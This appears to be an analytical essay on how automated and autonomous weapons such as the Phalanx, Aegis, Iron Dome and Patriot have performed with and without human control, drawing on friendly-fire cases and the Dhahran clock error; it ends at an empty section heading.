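# Automated weapons with and without people present: how well they have performed and how far they can be trusted

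## What does it mean for a weapon to work with or without a human?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Examples include some guns that defend warships against missiles, some air defence batteries, and some munitions that circle over an area until their sensors find a target. Weapons with part of this ability date back to the Second World War. A history by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, begins with the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped against German submarines from May 1943. It used underwater microphones to home in on their noise. Kamikaze raids in 1945, and then the fear of atomic attack from the air, pushed the US military to automate parts of its air defences.

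Writers on military affairs often cite this history in the weapons' favour. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) called autonomous weapons "a mainstay of modern militaries for decades" and included the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. The history supports Wood's remark, which is about use. A stronger claim, also common, is that automated weapons perform well for long periods, with or without people present. This is harder to judge because it can mean several things. "Without people" can mean that nobody stands beside the weapon, that nobody approves its shots, or that nobody could halt it. "Perform well" can mean being ready, hitting targets, or not harming anyone else. "Long periods" can mean years of standing guard or years of fighting.

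### Definitions and operating modes

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, a US Defense Department policy first issued in 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to engage. An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target, from the decision to fire to the result.

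The directive distinguishes operator-supervised weapons within this class. They select their own targets, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still search for, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer toward the target by itself, so long as the operator chooses what to attack. The operator may choose a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

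The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular phrases. The human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one. The primer adds that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication, so a crude device can be more autonomous than an advanced missile. It also notes that no agreed international definition exists. A naval mine nearly fits the wording of the US definition because it explodes when a ship comes, with no operator involved, but Directive 3000.09 excludes mines by name. Anyone who cites mines as evidence about autonomous weapons is therefore using the term more broadly than the Pentagon does.

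Many weapons can run in more than one mode. The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system made up of a radar, a control station and separate launchers, has two. In semi-automatic mode, a weapon fires only after a person authorises the shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the computer classifies each object on the radar, sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, and recommends an action, and an operator then decides whether to go ahead. In automatic mode, a weapon fires unless a person stops it. An inattentive operator may therefore let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode lets the system fire at whatever the computer has classified as hostile, even if the classification is wrong.

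The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army has stopped using the automatic mode because of past friendly fire (attacks on one's own or allied forces), although the system still has the mode. This is in slight tension with *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. Hawley argued that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for direct human participation and need more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides. Unless the system has changed a good deal since then, crews must now approve some shots with very little time to think.

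Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers the weapon and decides when it fires. The directive's nearest term, "remotely operated platform", requires an operator who is in active control but not physically on the platform. It leaves open which other functions the machine performs by itself. The National Defense University's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* warns that planners who call a remotely controlled weapon autonomous may overrate how well it will work where the enemy jams the radio. It also warns that they may underrate the chance of a weapon attacking independently if they call it remotely operated when it can also select targets.

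A weapon's technical capacity does not determine how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator performs its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that the drone had attacked there without any data link to an operator.

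### Presence, approval and the power to stop

The phrase "with or without a human" becomes clearer when split into three questions: is a person at the weapon, does a person approve each shot, and can a person stop it in time?

| Weapon | Is a person at the weapon? | Does a person approve each shot? | Can a person stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | No | No; the last human decision is to lay and arm it | Ordinarily no |
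| Ship's gun in automatic mode | People are aboard the ship, at a control panel rather than at the gun | No | Yes in principle, by an override, but they may have only seconds |
| Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode | Nearby; the crew sits in the control station and the launchers are uncrewed | Yes | Yes; nothing fires without approval, and the crew can abort a missile in flight |
| Remotely driven machine-gun robot | No | Yes; the operator fires the gun | Yes; without a radio link the operator cannot fire it either |
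| Munition that recognises its own target | No | No; a person launches it toward an area or a kind of target | Only if it has a working link and somebody is watching |

The phrase "with or without people" describes only whether people are present, which is a poor guide to whether they control the weapon. A mine and an armed robot can both operate with nobody beside them, but a gunner fires the robot remotely. The Phalanx has a ship's crew around it, yet it automatically detects targets, evaluates threats, fires and checks whether the target has been destroyed, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an official US fact sheet.

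An uncrewed weapon may depend heavily on people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats need a continuous link to an operator, and that most become useless when an enemy or the terrain cuts it. The Ukrainian ground robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days also relied on such a link, so its record reflects the distant gunner's performance as well as the machine's.

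Munitions that find their own targets are the clearest case of attack without human approval. Just Security dates the Israeli Harpy, which detects and destroys radar transmitters, to the early 1990s. The Russian V2U, which appeared in 2025, can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, but also holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a machine receives only a goal and works out the rest.

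US policy does not require a person to approve each shot, although officials and commentators often assume it does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) lists this assumption among the myths about Directive 3000.09.

Whether a person can stop a weapon in time is the hardest of the three questions to answer from a manual. An override switch is of little use if the attack is over before anyone can judge it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum decision time because an operator with less than a few seconds to think can end up approving attacks without scrutiny. However, the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which include a ship's gun facing an incoming missile.

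An operator needs training as well as time. Hawley concluded from the Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. A crew that accepts every recommendation because it cannot tell good ones from bad adds little more than a short delay. The "yes" entries for the Patriot in the table therefore describe only what the mode allows.

### Three measures of performing well

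A weapon can perform well by being *ready when needed*. This is mainly a matter of reliability, the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions. GulfLINK records that the Phalanx exceeded its maintenance and reliability specifications in early trials aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977. That is useful for a captain to know, but it doesn't show whether the gun might fire on a friendly helicopter.

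A weapon may also perform well in that it *hits what it should*, measured by the share of proper targets it stops. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) reports this separately from reliability. The distinction matters because even an interceptor that always hits is no help when the radar is down. The Patriot intercepted every target in the five flight-test engagements that DOT&E recorded in 2017. In earlier trials, however, DOT&E had found that the Patriot's ground equipment missed its reliability threshold, which it would have met if the radar had reached its own goal.

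Finally, a weapon should *spare what it should*. It fails when it makes an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. Friendly fire is one kind, and harm to civilians may be another. A weapon can do badly on this measure while doing well on others, as the Patriot did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas under its protection, though engaging a missile does not necessarily mean destroying it, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, a report on a study by the Defense Science Board. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the same war and called the rate unacceptable. Hawley gives the count as two out of eleven.

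The error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted per engagement or per flight. Two mistakes in eleven engagements is a very high rate, but it would be much lower as a share of all the allied flights that passed within the Patriots' reach. A commander deciding whether to trust the system's recommendation to fire needs the rate per engagement, while a pilot who must fly past the battery needs the rate per flight.

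There is also a trade-off between hitting targets and sparing friendly forces, since a weapon could avoid all friendly fire by never firing. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in its directive, where it asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The department explains that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

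The right measure for automated weapons depends on the claim. If the claim is that such weapons can stand guard for years, the measure is readiness, and time in service is a sensible unit. This is a harder test when nobody is present, because no crew is there to clear a jam or reload. If the claim is that they stop attacks, the evidence must be hits in realistic engagements. Time in service hardly counts, because a gun that has fired at one missile in twenty years at sea has only one result. If the claim is that people can safely leave them alone, the measure is sparing, meaning whether they hold fire on things they should not attack. The evidence must come from periods when the weapon was free to fire and such things were nearby, so twenty quiet years on an empty sea would prove very little.

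Assessing a weapon with and without people also requires comparing the same weapon under both conditions, because its record under supervision is not enough to show how it would perform unsupervised. When a Patriot operator rejects a bad recommendation, the unintended engagement never happens and does not appear in the system's record. Results in semi-automatic mode therefore reflect the combined performance of the machine and its crew. They may make the machine look better than it is, or worse if operators hesitate or make mistakes.

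### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

Armed forces now use software that combines data from many sensors, proposes targets and assigns drones or missiles to them, and there is a dispute over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include such software. The dispute was sharpened by a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, which on 5 June 2026 gave the US secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline fell in early September, but in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

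CSIS argues that an autonomous weapon should be defined as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. It bases this on the directive's wording, which concerns what a system does rather than what it is made of. If a program picks the target and orders a drone to strike, a review of the drone alone will miss the program that made the choice. CSIS expects software to do this "soon" without an operator in the loop, so its argument is partly about future systems.

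An article in Just Security argues for updating the directive rather than overhauling it. The article agrees that the place of AI command software is unclear and says the Pentagon should specify which systems belong in which category. It also finds a gap in the existing rules for ordinary munitions. For example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks might scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt down single tanks are still engaging the group that a person selected.

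CSIS seems right about where the choice of target takes place, but its proposal goes too far by also applying the directive to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that only sorts intelligence reports for an analyst. The test of whether a system selects and engages targets is narrower and would already cover the software that worries CSIS.

How we define a working weapon affects how we count successes and failures. Suppose a targeting program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and sends a munition to attack it. The munition was ready and hit its assigned target, so a tally that covers only munitions might miss the error, even though the program and the munition together attacked people they should have spared.

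## How well have automated air defences performed?

Air defences offer the best test of whether automated weapons perform well, because they have been in service for decades and some have fired hundreds of times in combat. Their public record is good but limited. Several systems have stopped a lot of incoming fire, but nearly all the figures come from the armed forces that own them. Those forces seldom published their misses and rarely said whether a weapon was in automatic mode when it fired.

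### How the systems work

The Phalanx carries a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a gun on one mount, so it can work separately from the ship's main combat system. When the search radar detects an object, the computer measures its speed and course and compares them with criteria that people set in advance, chiefly whether the object is moving fast enough and heading closely enough toward the ship to be a threat. If the object meets them and the system is in automatic mode, the gun fires. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them, a technique that Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls closed-loop spotting. The gun fires again if the computer finds that the target is still a threat; otherwise, the radar resumes its search. Sailors can also fire the gun manually.

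The US Army's land version, usually called C-RAM or Centurion, defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* (Rogoway, 2020) explains the main differences from the ship's gun. The ship's gun fires dense metal rounds that fall into the sea if they miss. On land they would fall on people, so the Army uses shells that blow themselves up in the air. The land gun's software must also estimate whether an incoming round will land in the protected area. The gun receives target tracks from other radars, and the same network sounds an alarm so that people can take cover.

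Aegis is a much larger system, made up of the main radar of a cruiser or destroyer, its computers and the weapons they direct, including missiles with a range of up to 90 nautical miles. It also uses data from other ships and aircraft to track what is in the sky. Aegis can engage targets without a person firing each shot, under conditions that the crew sets. Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that it does so by fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards, which they often cannot do with software that learns from data.

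Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, fires guided interceptors at short-range rockets. Its radar tracks a rocket soon after launch, and its computer predicts where the rocket will fall. If that is open country, the battery normally does not fire. Otherwise it launches an interceptor that explodes close to the rocket. In most published descriptions, a soldier approves the interceptor's launch and has seconds to do so.

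### The Phalanx at sea

The aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea became the first ship to carry a Phalanx in 1980. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009), a presentation by an Army test official, reports that the first combat intercept by any Phalanx came in March 2006, from a land-based gun in Iraq. Shipboard Phalanxes had by then served for about 26 years without stopping an enemy missile, largely because few enemies fired at the ships that carried them. Two Iraqi missiles did hit one of those ships, the frigate USS Stark, in 1987, killing 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. This does not count as a miss, but the Phalanx still failed to protect the ship.

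The clearest success at sea came on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to stop a cruise missile that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired over the Red Sea. A defence official confirmed that the missile got within a nautical mile of the ship, but declined to say why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it earlier (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was about four seconds from impact and that the gun fired for two or three seconds (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*).

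Neither account specifies the gun's mode or who, if anyone, ordered the burst. A sailor could have had time to give the order, though the four seconds might suggest otherwise. The radar may have followed the missile for several miles, and at the speed Schuster assumed, the missile would have taken about six seconds to cover each mile.

### The Phalanx on land

The land version has a longer combat record. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reported that the system made its hundredth successful intercept in late March 2008, two years after its first. The Army office that ran the programme supplied the count and credited the wider network with more than 1,500 local warnings since July 2005. It did not say how many times the guns had fired and missed.

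The Army probably knows how well C-RAM has performed. Bloodsworth described a team that worked around the clock to analyse every event, "successes and failures", and sent the classified data to the programme's office in Alabama. The public evidence is vaguer. In *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a 2006 assessment, the Pentagon's testing office found the system "very effective in reducing casualties" but gave no figures. It assessed the sensors and alarms together with the gun, which then protected only one base. Rogoway reported success rates of 60% to 80%, but only as hearsay.

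An attack on Kabul airport in August 2021 shows how much a success rate depends on which rockets are counted. Attackers fired five rockets. Defense Daily reported that the gun intercepted one, three landed outside the airfield and one landed inside without doing harm. The success rate is one in five if every rocket counts, or one in two if the three that fell outside are excluded. The rocket that landed inside might not count as a failure either, if the software correctly predicted that it would do no harm. These rates also leave out harm outside the area the gun protects. When militants fired seven rockets at the US embassy in Baghdad in November 2020, the gun engaged, but rockets that fell outside the fortified zone killed a child.

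The guns are now used against drones as well. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack* describes their use in Baghdad in 2026, during the war with Iran. The US Army says it shot down more than 1,400 Iranian missiles and drones in that war and the 12-day war of 2025, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. That total covers all of the Army's air defences, so it is weak evidence of how well the Phalanx performed.

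### Aegis in the Red Sea

Ships with Aegis did most of the US Navy's shooting against the Houthis from October 2023. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, gave the fullest tally in January 2025. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from the ships' main guns. The tally leaves out the Phalanx.

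It is hard to tell from these figures how many engagements there were. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), a report on the same speech, says the missiles and shells were fired in "380 separate engagements". But 220 missiles and 160 shells add up to 380, so someone probably mistook the number of rounds for the number of engagements. The Navy separately said that its ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles. Janes reported that one carrier group counted 770 engagements in a nine-month deployment, but that count included "non-kinetic" engagements, a term that covers electronic jamming. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* counts 51 engagements for the destroyer USS Carney, which fired the first shots of the campaign.

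None of these is a success rate. McLane said that ships used about two rounds per incoming missile, but crews may have fired pairs to be safe or fired again after a miss. Collins, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, testified to the Senate that SM-6 missiles had shown "high reliability and effectiveness" in the defence of Israel, but outsiders cannot check this without the numbers. The Navy has reported no Houthi hit on a US warship in the campaign, which is better evidence that the defences worked. This is due in good part to Aegis, though fighter jets also shot down drones and some missiles would have missed anyway.

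### The dispute over Iron Dome

Iron Dome has made far more interceptions than the other systems, and its success rate is the most disputed. The Israeli military reported 421 interceptions and a success rate of about 84% during eight days of fighting with Hamas and other groups in Gaza in November 2012. For the war of summer 2014, it reported about 735 interceptions and a rate of about 90%. These rates cover only rockets that the batteries tried to stop, and exclude those that the computer classified as harmless.

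Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued that the true rate in 2012 was perhaps 5% or lower. Postol worked from videos of the smoke trails that interceptors leave. An interceptor destroys a rocket by spraying it with fragments, and in Postol's analysis these reliably reach the warhead in the rocket's nose only if the interceptor meets the rocket almost head-on. Most of the trails seemed to show interceptors approaching from the side or from behind. Postol credited Israel's low casualties mainly to its sirens and shelters.

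Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defence organisation, and other defenders of the system replied that the videos could not support this. A rocket's motor burns out early in its flight, so the rocket is usually invisible on film and the viewer has to guess the angle at which the interceptor met it. The videos were also a small, non-random sample. Rubin and others pointed instead to the limited damage in the towns Iron Dome protected.

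The two sides were partly counting different things. An interceptor that breaks a rocket apart but leaves the warhead intact might count as a success for the battery, but Postol would count it as a failure because the warhead can still explode on the ground. Even so, a rate of 5% is hard to believe, because it would mean that about 400 of the rockets Israel counted as intercepted in 2012 came down with live warheads, mostly in or near built-up areas. Israel reported about 60 hits in those areas, though it has not released the radar data that could settle the matter. The official rates are plausible, but outsiders have not confirmed them.

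Iron Dome has also fired at the wrong targets. In March 2018 its batteries launched about 20 interceptors at what turned out to be machine-gun fire from Gaza, and in May 2021 it shot down one of the Israeli military's own drones. It is unclear from public accounts which mode the system was in on either occasion.

### Accidents and friendly fire

The best-known Phalanx accident happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq had fired a missile toward the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The crew of the frigate USS Jarrett had put its Phalanx in automatic mode with the Missouri two or three miles away. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst without anyone on the Jarrett choosing the target. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but no one was hurt. A British destroyer shot down the Iraqi missile.

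During an exercise on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a gunnery target. The ship's radar had locked onto the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. A review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer ordered it to fire too soon, while the aircraft was still within range. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* reports this finding, although it introduces the case as a warning about autonomy.

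A more serious recent case involved Aegis. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

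USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet after its captain decided to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy investigators' view that this decision was wrong given all the information available. The public accounts do not specify which mode the ship's Aegis system was in, but because the captain made the decision, the system did not fire by itself.

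But the captain was relying on a faulty picture. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. A data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The crew believed all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, and mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. After a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of joint training as a cause. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

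Software was part of the problem. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault had also affected other ships, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. More than 30 Navy warships had fought in the region, so some may have fired successfully with the same fault.

If ships fired 220 missiles at about two per target, they engaged roughly 110 targets with missiles, and two unintended engagements would be an error rate of about 2%. The rate is about 0.5% if measured against all of the more than 400 targets, but that total includes targets that aircraft engaged. Both rates are far below the Patriot's 18% in Iraq in 2003. Neither is very solid, because the two mistakes happened within about a minute of each other and had the same causes. The figures also leave out the earlier history of Aegis, including the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down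 an Iranian airliner in 1988.

In February 2024, during the same campaign, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake. The drone survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to a report carried by Ubirata Online. A count of aircraft losses alone would leave out friendly fire incidents like this one.

In the worst known friendly-fire case of the 2026 war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in the first days of the war. All six aviators survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own raid had caused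 the confusion. If the magazine is right, a pilot fired rather than a ground-based system, and the case is not evidence against automated ground-based air defence.

### How often did the weapons fire by themselves?

Of all these cases, only the Jarrett's clearly involved a weapon in automatic mode, and it was an accident. We can therefore learn little from the successes about how the weapons perform when nobody approves the shots. Nor can we conclude that automatic fire is usually a mistake, because investigators look closely at accidents and publish some of what they find, while a successful shot gets only a brief mention in a press release.

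A person tends to be involved where the usual practice is public. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* says that the land Phalanx could engage without supervision, but US doctrine requires someone to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of friendly fire. The system can also abort an engagement when a person might not. Rider quotes the programme's director as saying that it automatically aborted some possible engagements because its shells might have endangered friendly aircraft.

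But people may have little control even when they are involved. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The Gettysburg is a partial exception, since its captain actively chose to fire. Automatic mode probably would not have done better that night, because its rules would have used the same faulty data.

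The good results also come from favourable conditions. Most of these weapons defend one ship, base or town against objects that fly toward it at high speed, and few civilian objects do that. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* lists defending a ship at sea among the uses of autonomy that pose relatively little risk to bystanders. The advantage shrinks when friendly forces are close by, as it did for the Jarrett and the Gettysburg. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, concluded from the record of the Phalanx and its land version that such weapons need safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire and friendly fire.

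Automated air defences also need many people. The U.S. Army's *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* describes soldiers and sailors on alert day and night to run and maintain the guns at a large base in Baghdad. Another Army article, *Army Phalanx gun arrives in Iraq*, calls the gun "only as good as the Soldiers manning the defense system". In the Red Sea, ships sent their data ashore after a fight, and McLane said that analysts had cut the time they needed from about 40 days to 48 hours. When they found a software problem, specialists flew out to the ship. None of the figures above come from a Phalanx that ran alone for months without this help.

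## Why did the Patriot missile defence fail in 1991 and 2003?

The Patriot has failed in two opposite ways. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, a battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Crews were on duty each time, so these cases are weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. They are better evidence of how much a crew can help when it does not know what is wrong with the machine.

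### The clock error at Dhahran

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions to guard bases and cities against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 mph. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the failure to a rounding error that mattered little in the Patriot's original role.

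When the radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it will appear next. It then examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and continues tracking it.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick of the clock. A battery that has run for 100 hours has counted 3.6 million ticks:

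3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO converted the error into the distance by which the range gate missed its proper place:

| Hours running | Ticks counted | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile moving at about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 mph that GAO gives for a Scud. At GAO's speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which leads to the same conclusion. Army officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had run for five times as long. The error was almost harmless in the role the engineers had planned for. It would have moved the gate by about nine metres for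 an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph after four hours of operation.

On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit an Army barracks. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

The Army had two weeks' warning of the problem. On 11 February its Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Nobody used the Israeli data to make the simple calculation that the gate would shift by 50% after twenty hours, leaving the battery useless. On 21 February the office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the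 day after the attack.

Until the software fix arrived, crews could have kept the error small by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The crew at Dhahran could have done this if anyone had told them how long the system could run safely between restarts.

The clock error explains why the battery did not try to stop the Scud. A restart still might not have saved the soldiers, because even with an accurate clock the battery could have missed. The Army's project manager said the Patriot had succeeded against 70% of the Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported that the two main documents behind this claim did not support it.

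The failure at Dhahran counts against treating hours in service as evidence of reliability. The battery became less able to intercept a missile with each hour it ran without an attack, and nothing revealed this until a Scud arrived.

### The Tornado

After the Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving the Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The money seems to have been well spent against those targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted eight of the nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries had no general role against aircraft in that war, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

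Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The system sent an identification query and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives several reasons for the mistake. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending jet, because they covered the many types in use around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted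 identification code, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put the time available at less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different stages of the engagement, but the difference matters when judging the crew, because a person can question a symbol on a screen in a minute but can do very little in ten seconds.

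American and British officials also disagreed about the cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there were several causes, including the transponder, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement. The British account is more convincing because transponders fail from time to time, and a procedure that treats a silent aircraft on an ordinary approach as a missile will eventually kill somebody.

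### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system could fire. Hawley explains that they had crews put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. A Patriot crew reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, where the staff also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, the crew of another battery nearer the front detected what they took to be the same missile and decided it was heading for them. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which describes the people at all three posts as "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

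There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding adds in *Machine Failing* that pulses from Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have put the false missile on both crews' screens.

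The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 and guided the interceptor into it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

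Other accounts differ from Hawley's. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the launch was deliberate and did not result from a misunderstanding about the mode. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found breaches of standard launch procedures but published no details. Such breaches are hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley's account is probably the best guide because it is the most detailed, and Hawley had read the investigators' documents and interviewed people for a separate Army assessment in 2004. However, the public evidence does not establish what the director meant.

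### Two errors in eleven engagements

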